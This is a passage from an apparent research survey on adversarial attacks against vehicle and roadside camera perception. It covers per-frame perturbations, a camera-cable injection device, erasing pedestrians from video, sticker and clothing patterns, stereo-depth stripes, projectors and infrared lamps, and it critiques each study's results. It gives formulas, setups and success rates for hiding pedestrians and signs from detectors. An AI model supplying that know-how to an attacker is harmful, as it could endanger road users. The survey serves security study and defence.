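Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) of the University of Bristol reached a much more pessimistic result in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*. They attacked the camera of a simulated car with the one-step fast gradient sign method and with SimBA, a black-box attack. Both attacks caused collisions in over 60% of urban scenarios and over 95% of motorway scenarios, compared with 12% and 3% without an attack. But even the most efficient attacks would have to run at least 60 times faster to meet a limit of 50 milliseconds from camera to decision, which implies that they took about three seconds or more to compute. A simulation, unlike real traffic, can be paused while an attack is computed, so the collision rates presumably describe an attacker far faster than the one Huang and colleagues timed.

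The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, so its running time depends mainly on the model's size and how well the code is written. It does not always take three seconds. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran the method live on the onboard computer of a small robot car. The car's model was a compact network that took the lower half of each picture as input and returned a point to steer towards. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run. The table gives the average distance from the car's normal steering value, in the study's own units, and the loss of frame rate.

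| What the attacker did | Change in steering | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | – |
| Added a one-step perturbation | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Added a ten-step perturbation | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Added random noise | 0.196 | 1.2% |
| Replaced frames with a synthetic road image | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 74.8% |
| Replaced the steering command | 0.723 | 0.3% |

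A one-step attack can run live on a small onboard computer if the model is small. The ten-step attack was too slow to run live, making processing take about 35 times as long even though Nguyen and colleagues applied it only to every third frame. The attack shared a processor with the driving software, so it took computing time from that software as well as altering its input. Both effects probably contributed to the larger steering error.

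The perturbations in these tests were also large. The limit works out to about 57 brightness levels out of 255, seven times the usual limit of eight. The ten-step attack started from random noise that could already reach that limit, and its ten steps combined could change a pixel value by only a tenth of the limit. Much of the perturbation was therefore random noise, and random noise alone did disturb the steering.

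### Patterns calculated in advance

A precomputed attack avoids the time limit because applying a finished pattern takes very little computation. *TOG* reports that its universal perturbation requires almost no computation during the attack.

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) built hardware to deliver such a pattern. They put a small computer between a USB camera and the machine running the detector. The computer emulates the camera, adds the pattern to each frame and passes the result on. The attacker needs physical access to the cable but doesn't have to break into the detector's operating system. Unlike a printed pattern, the added one reaches the model undistorted from every viewing angle.

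The researchers calculated the pattern from a 30-second clip recorded on one map in the CARLA simulator, then tested it on clips from seven maps with different surroundings, weather and times of day. No pixel value changed by more than about eight levels. The detector output an average of 346 boxes per frame on the map used for the calculation and between 25 and 100 on the other six. The attack was much weaker on those six maps, but dozens of false boxes would still be a serious problem for the software that receives them. A pattern made with *TOG*'s method produced at most about three boxes on any map.

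Wu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to gradually reducing the step size during the calculation, which stopped the pattern from shifting between one set of false boxes and another. They argue that earlier researchers missed this shifting because they measured attacks by mean average precision, which falls to zero whether a detector outputs nothing or hundreds of false boxes.

The researchers' own third measure has a similar weakness. It is the share of boxes that are the same with and without the attack, and on unfamiliar maps it fell to between 0.3% and 11%. But the total includes the false boxes, so adding hundreds of them pushes the share towards zero even if the detector still finds every real car. These results show that the attack makes false objects appear, but they give little evidence about whether real objects vanished.

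A fixed pattern also cannot follow one pedestrian across the picture or put a false sign where the road bends. The attacker must have the model's parameters beforehand or rely on a pattern made for another model also working on this one, and a software update may make the pattern ineffective. Because the pattern never changes, averaging many frames from a moving camera would blur the scene away and could leave the pattern visible to an investigator.

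For comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran a per-frame version of the attack at 12.44 frames per second on a desktop graphics card. They call this real time because it is faster than the 10 frames per second of KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings. But each frame takes about 80 milliseconds, more than twice the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

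Between the two lies a pattern made for one particular video. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, designed one to hide objects. Jacob and Shao work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and the paper has in mind cameras that watch for people near machines. For a clip with B frames x₁ to x_B, the attack finds the single perturbation δ that minimises

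−(1/B) Σ_b L(f(x_b + δ), f(x_b)) + Σ_c (λ₁‖δ_c‖\* + ½λ₂‖δ_c‖²_F)

The first part favours a perturbation δ that pushes the detector's output away from its normal output, averaged over all frames. The second part penalises the perturbation in each colour channel c, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. ‖δ_c‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the channel's pixel grid, and ‖δ_c‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the grid's squared values. Keeping the nuclear norm small produces a perturbation made of a few broad patterns instead of scattered specks.

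Broad patterns are preferable because changes that are hard to notice in a still image can stand out in video. When Jacob and colleagues used a penalty that favours changing only a few pixels, the changes flickered and trailed behind moving objects. Penalising the nuclear norm instead moved most of the perturbation into the background. Against Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, they report that this method hid objects better than two earlier attacks of the same family, with less computation.

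The average runs over every frame of the clip, so the attacker needs the footage before calculating the pattern. On a live feed, those frames have not been captured yet. An attacker could use earlier footage from the same camera and hope the live feed looks similar, which is plausible for a fixed factory camera but much less so for a car.

### Removing people from the picture

The object-removal attack that Hasan and colleagues described in August 2026 saves time in another way, because it never consults the victim's detector.

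The attack erases pedestrians from the video in four stages. It first runs its own object detector to put a box around every pedestrian. For each box, it finds the most recent earlier frame in which no detected person overlapped that area, and copies the background from there. It then blends the copy into its surroundings, trying several border widths and keeping the one that leaves the faintest seam. Finally, it rebuilds the frame with all the boxes filled in. The method works only if the camera stays still, because the same pixels must show the same piece of road.

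Hasan and colleagues tested the attack on 28 daytime videos from an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina. They sampled one frame every two seconds, which gave them 191 frames covering a little over six minutes of traffic. With YOLO26, a current detector, the attack removed every pedestrian detection in 94.48% of the counted frames at 720p and 88.96% at 1080p. The total number of detections fell by 97.59% at 720p and 91.21% at 1080p.

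The count leaves out frames with no detected pedestrian or no clean background. The two percentages are consistent with 154 and 145 successes out of 163 frames, the number left after excluding the first frame of each of the 28 videos, which has no earlier frame to copy from. If that is the total, the two resolutions differ by nine successful frames. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the detector finding more people in the sharper images, including some with no clean background behind them. In a few other cases, the detector found someone in the altered frame whom it had missed in the original, even though the attack had not changed that area.

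With Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, the success rate was only 70.55% to 74.69%. This detector reported many pedestrians who did not exist. In those places, the attack pasted road over road, and the detector made the same false detection again.

A perturbation exploits a weakness in the model, causing it to miss a pedestrian who is still in the image. Object removal deletes the pedestrian from the image itself, so a detector that detects nobody is correct about the image it received. Training a more robust detector would therefore not help, and a person watching the screen would also see an empty crossing. Because the attack changes only the image, it also cannot correct the detector's own mistakes.

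The attack can remove only the pedestrians it detects. The study appears to use the same detector to locate the pedestrians and to check whether they had been removed. A roadside system with a different or better detector might notice a person the attacker's detector missed, because that person would still be in the picture.

The two-second sampling probably also helped the attack. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly three metres between samples, so the previous frame often shows empty pavement where the pedestrian now is. At full frame rate, the attack would need a view from dozens of frames earlier, which is feasible if it stores them. Someone who waits at the kerb for a minute is harder to hide, because the last clean view is then a minute old and the shadows or parked cars may have changed. The experiment also detected only people, so a copied patch could contain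 part of a passing van. Separate frames also cannot show whether the pasted areas flicker in video.

Hasan and colleagues tested whether existing forgery detectors would catch the altered video. Three kinds of pretrained model were about as accurate as guessing, at roughly 50% to 55%, and labelled most frames as forged, including genuine ones. These models judged each frame separately. Comparing frames over time might work better, because the middle of each pasted area is a pixel-for-pixel copy from an earlier frame. Real camera noise never repeats exactly, so an exact match would suggest forgery, although later video compression could obscure it.

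The times of 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, measured on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor, correspond to about 6 to 14 frames per second. YOLO was the fastest, at about 13.5 frames per second at 720p and 10.3 at 1080p. The 1080p rate is just above the 10 frames per second that the 2024 survey of detector attacks gives as the minimum for traffic monitoring. A roadside computer would usually be much slower than an A100, so an attacker would need a smaller detector or a second machine.

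### Attacking only some frames

An attacker who doesn't need to alter every frame has more time to work on the ones they do alter. *AD$^2$* (2026) tested intermittent attacks in CARLA on driving agents that turn camera images directly into driving commands, so the altered images affected where the car went next. Perturbing only intermittent frames significantly degraded the driving. The study is about interference that reaches the camera through sound or electromagnetic waves, but its finding about intermittent frames should also hold for an attacker who edits the video stream.

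Skipping frames does not remove the delay. An attack that needs 0.3 seconds, as the false-object overlay did for its first box, can process only one frame in nine at 30 frames per second. The attacker must either hold back the original frame until the pattern is ready or apply the pattern to a newer one, and by then a car at 50 km/h has moved about four metres.

When to attack also depends on the goal. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to alter the video from the point where the detector would first find the sign to the point where the car can no longer stop. A short burst is better suited to creating a false obstacle, which might need to last only until the tracker registers it as an object.

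Attackers face a different timing problem with models that read several frames together. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) left out the three top-ranked models in a public driving competition because they take video as input, and the attack methods of the time did not apply to them. A video classifier gives one label to a whole clip, such as "person falling". If it reads 16 frames at a time, the attacker can alter 16 times as many pixel values as in a single image, which should make the model easier to mislead. But on a live feed the attacker does not know where each group of 16 begins, so a sequence of 16 perturbations would have to work from any starting point. Repeating the same pattern in every frame solves this problem, but it leaves the differences between frames, and so most of the information about movement, unchanged.

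### Making the detector late

False boxes slow non-maximum suppression because it compares the candidates that pass the score threshold with one another. In a normal frame, few of the 10,647 candidates pass, and if twenty do, they make only 190 pairs. If an attacker pushed every candidate above the threshold, there would be about 57 million pairs. Real software compares many pairs at once and often caps the number of boxes, so the delay grows far less than the number of pairs.

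The tracker is usually more vulnerable than the suppression step because it has to match each new detection with the objects it already follows. In *SlowPerception*, phantom objects required hundreds of times more processing in tracking than in suppression. Wu and colleagues' cable attack left 346 boxes after suppression on its training map. If the next frame also had 346, there would be about 120,000 possible matches, so a pattern made to create false objects might also slow the tracker badly. Wu and colleagues counted boxes but did not measure the delay.

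An attacker who controls the stream can hold frames back. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, this cut a robot car's frame rate by three-quarters but hardly changed its steering. The car was moving at one or two metres per second along a marked track, where an old frame is nearly as good as a new one. If a car travelling at 50 km/h lost the same share of frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera, it would move 1.9 metres between frames instead of half a metre. For an attacker, the advantage of flooding the detector with boxes is that the video still arrives on time, so a monitor that checks only the incoming stream would find nothing wrong.

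### When a subtle change is worth the trouble

Attackers who can alter every pixel could also replace the whole image, so they may have little reason to use a perturbation. The robot-car results support this. Replacing frames with a synthetic road image changed the steering by 0.342 and took very little computation, while the one-step perturbation changed it by 0.272. Ten runs of each are too few to say that replacement was stronger, but it was no weaker. Replacing the steering command had a larger effect on average, though it varied widely between runs, and an attacker who can do that does not need to alter the images.

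*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* argues that a driver would notice arbitrary scenes on the car's display but not a faint perturbation. This is right only if the display shows the altered video. If the display receives the video before the attacker alters it, the driver sees the true scene whatever the model receives, and the attacker gains nothing by keeping the perturbation faint. If the display draws the detector's boxes, the driver would notice an attack that produces 346 false boxes, however faint the perturbation.

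A better reason to alter the video rather than replace it is that other automatic checks can expose a replacement. A replacement video has to agree with the system's other measurements. If the car brakes, the road in the picture must slow down, and if a traffic light changes, the picture must change with it. A perturbed video stays consistent because it still shows the real scene, and so does a video with an object removed, except in the pasted areas. A loop of old footage might still go undetected for hours on a fixed camera over an empty car park at night.

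Subtle changes also help when the attacker wants to succeed more than once, or expects someone to review the recording after an accident. If the attacker wants only a single crash and nobody is watching, freezing or replacing the video is simpler and more reliable.

At the end of their cable study, Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that a manufacturer could build the perturbation into the camera itself. This is the clearest case for using a fixed, faint pattern. The camera would have to pass for a normal product through installation, inspection and months of use, so it could not replace the scene. It might also have too little spare computing power to compute a new perturbation for each frame. Digitally signing each frame inside the camera would not expose the pattern, because the signed image would already contain it.

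## Experiments with printed patterns and altered objects

An attacker who cannot reach the video stream has to put the pattern where the camera will film it, and cannot adjust it from frame to frame as its appearance in the image changes. If a one-metre object 10 metres away spans 100 pixels in a car camera's image, a stop sign 76 centimetres across spans 19 pixels at 40 metres and 76 pixels at 10 metres. During that approach, a sticker on the sign grows fourfold in the image, tilts and changes brightness, and at first its finer details are too small for the camera to resolve. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that perturbations calculated for a single image often stop working after minor changes of this kind.

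### One pattern for many views

Their remedy, expectation over transformation, builds these changes into the calculation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations. Each transformation t is one way the object might look to the camera, with its own distance, angle, lighting, camera noise and printing error. The attacker then looks for the altered design x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

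where E is the average over the transformations, P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label y\*, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x. The constant λ sets how much that difference counts.

Suppose an attacker checks three views to choose between two patterns that look equally conspicuous, so only the first term matters. The probabilities are invented.

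| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, 5 m | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Straight ahead, 15 m | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| From 30° to the side, 15 m | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average probability | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Average of log P | −1.04 | −0.54 |

Pattern A has the higher average probability but fails from the side. The logarithm penalises that failure heavily, so pattern B, which misleads the model from all three views, scores better on the objective.

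The algorithm can't check every possible view, so at each step it draws a random batch of views, averages the gradients and updates the pattern. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 simulated views. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier whose parameters they knew labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59. It labelled the turtle correctly in two photographs and the baseball in ten.

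The method generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of views. Because it optimises an average over simulated views, the attack is not guaranteed to work under a view or lighting condition that the attacker left out.

### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to road signs, combining real photographs taken under different conditions with simulated changes. Their attack minimises

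λ‖m · δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E_i [ L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(m · δ), y\*) ]

The mask m confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and tilts the perturbation to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies its distances from all the colours a printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches one of them, so the optimisation favours printable colours.

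The best-known experiment used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier report a 45 mph speed limit. The attack succeeded in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the sampled frames from a moving car. The laboratory images covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, drove along a straight track towards the sign at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and analysed every tenth frame. The classifier recognised the sign without stickers in every baseline frame.

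Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier, knew its parameters and trained it on only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, only about 70% of images received the chosen label, although 90% still received some wrong label. A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within 10 feet of the sign.

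The experiment showed that a printed pattern can keep working as the distance and angle change and the car moves. It did not include a detector to find the sign, a tracker or brakes. Wang and colleagues included all three in simulated drives, and the car never ran an altered sign. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) have since tested production cars against signs with stickers on them. Signs that carry written commands for a vision-language model exploit a different weakness, because they work through the meaning of the words.

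### Stickers on the lens

A sticker on the lens moves with the camera, so it stays in the same part of every frame and acts as a universal perturbation. The attacker does not have to allow for distance and angle, as with a printed sign, but loses almost all fine detail because a lens cannot focus on something touching it. Each dot on the sticker appears in the image as a soft, faint blob.

Blobs on a camera lens can also cause vision systems to make errors. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter used a mostly translucent sticker to make ImageNet classifiers report a chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time. *The Translucent Patch* (2021), by Zolfi and colleagues, aimed to hide stop signs from object detectors while leaving other objects detectable. Its patch reduced average precision for stop signs by about 42%. The two percentages are not comparable, because the first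 is a rate of wrong labels and the second is a fall in a detection score. Both attacks require someone to touch the camera, and cleaning the lens could end them.

### Clothing that hides people

People can wear printed patterns designed to hide them from detectors. These patterns have to keep working when the fabric folds, the wearer moves, or the viewing angle changes. Early designs put a patch on the front of the body. Later ones, such as AdvTexture, repeated the pattern over the whole garment, while NatPatch looked more natural but was somewhat less effective.

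*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs on YOLOv2, the detector they were designed to attack. AdvTexture, NatPatch and two earlier patches hid the wearer in 40% to 69% of images, compared with 13% to 17% for plain white, plain grey or random patterns. When tested against the same four patterns, YOLOv12n, a small detector from 2025, still found at least 95% of the people.

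AdvSerial itself targets roadside cameras, which look down on pedestrians from a height. Its designers optimised a clothing pattern on flat photographs, on a 3D figure in random poses, and on eight-frame sequences of the figure moving. The sequences are meant to produce gaps too long for a tracker to bridge. The loss for them is

1 − Σₜ wₜSₜ / Σₜ wₜ

where Sₜ is close to 1 if the detector misses the person in frame t and close to 0 if it finds them. Leaving aside two tuning constants, the weight wₜ is one plus the number of frames in a row, just before t, in which the person stayed hidden. If the detector finds the person only in the first of eight frames, the loss is 1/29, or 3%. If it finds them only in the last, the loss is 8/36, or 22%. The optimisation therefore favours long unbroken gaps over scattered misses.

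For the physical trials, the researchers printed the clothing and filmed it with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. People stood or walked 5 to 30 metres from the outdoor camera. The attack had used the parameters of YOLOv5n, and that model's score for the person fell below the detection threshold in 392 of 525 images (reported as 74.8%). The average confidence score fell from 84.30% to 39.38%.

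The paper's more visible figure, 89.71% against YOLOv2, is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues call it a simulation result and describe a simulated test set of 3,696 images, but no whole number of successes out of 3,696 rounds to 89.71%. 471 out of 525 does, so the figure may come from a different set of images.

Movement weakened the attack considerably. The table shows how often the detector still found the person in ten real videos. AdvReal is an earlier pattern from mostly the same team.

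| Clothing | Standing | Running | Swinging arms | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch | 75% | 83% | 89% | 85% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 49% | 61% | 53% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 16% | 29% | 36% |

Pedestrians are usually walking, and at the camera's 25 frames per second, a 36% detection rate means about nine detections a second. AdvSerial's lead over the older patterns may also be partly due to the test, because the researchers optimised their own pattern against YOLOv5n but took the others from released files, apparently made for YOLOv2.

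With real clothing, success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 also dropped almost to zero at some rear angles, although in simulation the pattern hid the wearer from behind in at least 95% of frames. Success in simulation fell to about 57% when the camera looked almost straight down, because the head and shoulders covered much of the pattern.

Distance helped the attacker, because Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, detected people fairly reliably close to the camera but less reliably further away. Based on the camera's published resolution and field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall would be only about 57 pixels high at 30 metres, which gives the detector little detail to use even without a patterned shirt.

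### Stripes that change the apparent distance

The attacks so far change what a model thinks an object is, or whether it sees one. A repeating pattern can instead change how far away the object seems to be. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity d, is larger for nearer objects. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, the distance is

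Z = fB / d

The software finds d by comparing a small area of one image with possible matches in the other and choosing the match with the lowest cost C. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, describe how repetition disturbs this choice. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

so several disparities fit almost equally well.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 20 centimetres apart, and an object 10 metres away carries vertical stripes that repeat every 5 centimetres. The correct disparity is 20 pixels, and the stripes repeat every 5 pixels in the image. Disparities of 15 and 25 pixels therefore also fit, giving distances of 13.3 and 8 metres. At 5 metres, the correct disparity and the stripe spacing both double, and the nearest false matches give distances of 6.7 and 4 metres. The proportional errors are the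 same, so a fixed set of stripes can work on an approaching camera without being optimised for different distances, provided the camera can resolve them.

In September 2026, researchers led by Sara Rampazzi reported finding this weakness in all the sensors, conventional stereo algorithms and AI models they tested, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. In a vehicle trial, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

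The announcement does not name the models or give distances, success rates, numbers of trials or failures. The team is due to present the full study in November. The vehicle trial used projected light, so it does not directly show how well a printed version would work. It made objects seem nearer than they were, which can cause needless hard braking. The announcement says a pattern can also make an obstacle seem farther away, which could be more dangerous, but describes no vehicle trial of this.

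Earlier work supports the general mechanism but suggests that stripes do not always work. *DepthVanish* tested a patch that simply repeated a pattern, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. The attack probably failed because the area around a small patch still matches correctly and helps the model choose the right disparity. A redesigned patch with optimised gaps between the repeated elements did mislead two stereo models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial Intel RealSense camera.

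*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reached a similar design by a different method. It searched for effective patches separately against different stereo models, and every successful pattern contained repeated blocks. The patterns also worked on models not used in the search. This is good evidence that the weakness lies in stereo matching itself rather than in one model's parameters.

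### Conditions that the tests leave out

The better physical studies have sound basic controls. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier recognised the clean sign from the same position, and Huang and colleagues included clothing with unoptimised patterns. These controls show that the calculated pattern caused the errors, but not how often the errors would occur elsewhere.

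Many experiments leave out weather. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which covers a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture, is an exception and reports real stereo images in varied weather. Huang and colleagues tested weather only in simulation, at 8 to 12 metres. The pattern made for YOLOv5 hid the person in 35% of images in sunshine, 28% in heavy rain, 67% on a clear night and 69% in fog. With ordinary clothing, the detector missed the person in 6%, 7%, 31% and 26% respectively. The attack worked best in the conditions where the detector already missed more people, so a high success rate at night or in fog includes many people the detector would have missed anyway.

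In most of these studies, the attacker also has the model's parameters. When Huang and colleagues tested an AdvSerial pattern made for YOLOv2 on YOLOv12n, the newer detector still found 92% of the people. Their results for Faster R-CNN conflict. In one comparison, a pattern made for YOLOv2 had a 79% success rate, but in their transfer tests, patterns made for YOLO models had success rates of only 4% to 30%. The lower range fits better with how poorly patterns generally transfer between different model designs.

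A physical test includes the camera's image processing, but usually for only one or two cameras. A smartphone sharpens and brightens images to please people, whereas a car's camera may process an image of the same sign quite differently. Researchers cannot tell how much of an attack's success depends on the camera they used unless they repeat the test on several.

Tracking over time can help or hurt the attacker, depending on how the tracker works. Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial against four trackers. It barely affected SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching their appearance and does not rely on repeated detections. The failure rate rose from 4.6% to 6.2%. For ByteTrack, which links detections from frame to frame, the failure rate rose from 8% to 89%. With DeepSORT, which also depends on detections, the longest period in which the tracker lost the person grew from 10 frames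 to 74. At 25 frames per second, 74 frames last about three seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to cross a traffic lane.

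## Experiments with light, screens and signals aimed at the camera

A printed pattern affects every passing camera until someone removes it. An attacker who uses light, a screen or an injected signal can instead wait for one vehicle, switch the attack on for a few seconds and leave nothing behind. However, these attacks need working equipment nearby, and ambient light can weaken most of them.

Attacks with light, screens or signals can either blind the camera or cause an error the attacker has chosen. Blinding makes the image too bright, too dark or too blurred to use. Causing a chosen error, such as the detection of a stop sign that is not there, requires enough control over the image to determine the model's output. Blinding is easier, but a system can check for it because an unusable image is usually easy to recognize. An attack that hides an object can work either way, and the only way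 to tell which is to compare the attacker's pattern with plain light or interference of the same strength.

### Projectors and lasers

In *SLAP* (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected patterns onto a real stop sign so that models would fail to detect it. A projector can only add light, and which colors are reflected depends on the surface. Red paint absorbs most green and blue light, so almost anything projected onto the red part of the sign appears as a shade of red.

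To find out which colours they could actually produce, the researchers shone a series of plain colours on the sign, filmed the results and trained a small network P to predict what the camera would record. The attack then looks for the projected image δ that minimises

E [ J(f(t + m · P(x, δ))) ] + λ‖P(x, δ) − x‖ + TV(δ)

In this formula, x is the picture of the sign, t is a road background, and m places the sign in that background at a random size and angle. J is the model's confidence that a stop sign is present. The second term limits how much the sign's appearance changes, and TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would smooth away. Gradients pass through P as through any other network, so the attacker can use the usual methods.

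Whether this works depends largely on ambient light. The projector, two metres from the sign, put about 800 lux of white light on it. (Lux measures the light falling on a surface; an office has around 500.) At 120 lux of ambient light, the projector can make a white area up to 7.7 times as bright as it was, and at 600 lux up to 2.3 times. On a sunny day, which Lovisotto and colleagues put at 18,000 lux, the factor is only 1.04, and the pattern practically disappears.

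In the indoor tests, the researchers filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30° to either side. At 120 lux, YOLOv3 and two sign classifiers missed it in more than 99% of frames. Mask R-CNN did better at short range, sometimes recognising the sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took 300 milliseconds per image compared with YOLOv3's 22. At 300 lux the attack was much weaker against Mask R-CNN and one of the classifiers, and by 600 lux it was clearly weaker against all four models.

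The researchers also tested the indoor patterns outdoors on a private road, driving towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, with headlights on and about 120 lux at the sign. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77%. The camera filmed the sign from 18 to about 7 metres away. A car at 50 km/h braking at an ordinary 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop, so at normal town speeds it would have to recognise the sign before reaching the stretch they tested. The baseline videos show the sign with no projection, so the comparison does not separate the pattern's effect from the effect of added light.

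The projected patterns also evaded SentiNet, a method for detecting physical attacks, more than 95% of the time. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's decision, then pastes that region onto other images to see whether it misleads the model there too. A sticker usually acts as such a region, but a projection covers the whole sign, so the result reflects SentiNet's assumption more than the general difficulty of detecting projections.

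A laser beam stays narrow and bright over longer distances, but it can draw only simple shapes, usually in one colour. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes the Embodied Laser Attack, a simulated attack on traffic signs in which a learned policy chooses the pattern. Simulation can show that the policy chooses suitable patterns, but not that a real beam would stay on a sign in daylight.

Flickering a lamp over a whole scene is simpler still, because the attacker doesn't have to aim at a particular object. The lamp shifts all the pixels in a frame in roughly the same way, so the attacker controls only about three numbers per frame, one for each colour. That gives 48 numbers over a 16-frame clip, compared with 2.4 million for an attacker who can alter a 224 × 224 video stream directly. This can be enough to fool a model that recognises actions from video, because it relies on differences between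 frames. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks don't need exact synchronisation with the camera, but that the attacker has to tailor the flicker to the recognition model. People can also see a lamp that changes from one video frame to the next.

### Screens

EvilEye puts a transparent display in front of the camera lens. Optically, the display acts like a lens sticker, so the camera sees only soft blobs, but the attacker can change them as the scene changes. Someone has to attach the display and leave it there, which makes it much easier to find than a projector across the road.

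Other researchers have displayed patches on a screen mounted on another vehicle. Unlike a printed patch, the screen can switch to a different pattern when the viewing angle changes. It also emits its own light, which is an advantage at dusk but not in sunshine. At 18,000 lux, white paper has a luminance of more than 5,000 candelas per square metre, while an ordinary computer monitor reaches about 300, so the monitor's white would look nearly black next to sunlit paintwork.

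### Infrared lamps that change with every frame

In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a physical attack keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera. They targeted two networks that estimate optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture between two frames. Surveillance and obstacle-avoidance systems can use optical flow to find moving objects.

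Optical flow relies on the assumption that an object keeps its brightness as it moves. In one dimension,

Iₓ · u + Iₜ = 0

where Iₓ is how much the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, Iₜ is how much it changes over time at a fixed pixel, and u is the movement in pixels per frame. Suppose an object's brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel from left to right, and the object moves two pixels to the right. At a fixed pixel the brightness falls by 20 levels, which gives u = 2. If a lamp on the object adds 20 levels between the two frames, Iₜ is zero and the object seems to stand still. If it adds 40, the object seems to move backwards. Most objects have places where brightness rises and others where it falls, so one lamp produces contradictory movements across the object. The networks learn more than this equation, but it explains why flickering lamps would disturb them.

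The researchers fixed nine infrared lamps to a plastic plate that moved along a track inside a dark box. They then worked in two stages, one slow and one fast.

In the slow stage, they stopped the plate at each position along the track and ran a genetic algorithm, which tries many lamp settings, keeps the best and recombines them with small random changes. The real lamps displayed each setting, the camera filmed the result, and the flow network processed it. The score rewarded blank or disordered flow and large changes in the lamps since the previous frame. Searching on the real equipment is slow, but it avoids the usual loss of effectiveness when a pattern calculated on a computer is shown to a real camera.

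In the fast stage, a small network trained on the search results produces a new set of nine brightness values for every frame. Its only input is the previous set, not the camera image, so once it starts, its sequence is fixed, and a car braking or turning would not change it.

You and colleagues do not report a measured response time. The calculation is probably fast enough, since a single layer with nine inputs and nine outputs has only 81 connections. Synchronizing the lamps with the camera's exposures looks harder, and the published procedure only waits one frame interval between updates.

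They also give no success rate. Their main score approaches 1 as the estimated flow becomes blank. In the one table that gives scores with and without the attack, a network named RAFT scored 0.81 to 0.90 without it and 0.91 to 0.94 with it. The scores without the attack are probably high because the average includes the motionless background. When the plate moved faster, the score under attack fell to 0.84, which RAFT also reached without the attack in the other test. The attack therefore seems to have an effect, but these results don't show that a tracker would lose the object.

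The conditions were also far from those on a road. The camera was 30 to 120 centimetres away, and the plate moved at no more than 33 centimetres per second, about 1.2 km/h. The attack worked best when the box's lights were at medium settings, because bright light drowned out the infrared and near-darkness left little flow to disturb. You and colleagues say that most cameras have no infrared filter, which is often true of night-vision cameras, but many colour cameras use one in daytime.

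### How a rolling shutter turns flicker into stripes

The attacks described so far change what is in view. An attacker can also exploit the way the sensor collects light, using a lamp that looks steady to a person to put a pattern in the image.

Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows. Each row starts collecting light 20 microseconds after the row above it and collects for 0.5 milliseconds. A lamp alternates between one millisecond on and one millisecond off.

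| Row | Collects light from | Lamp during that time |
|---|---|---|
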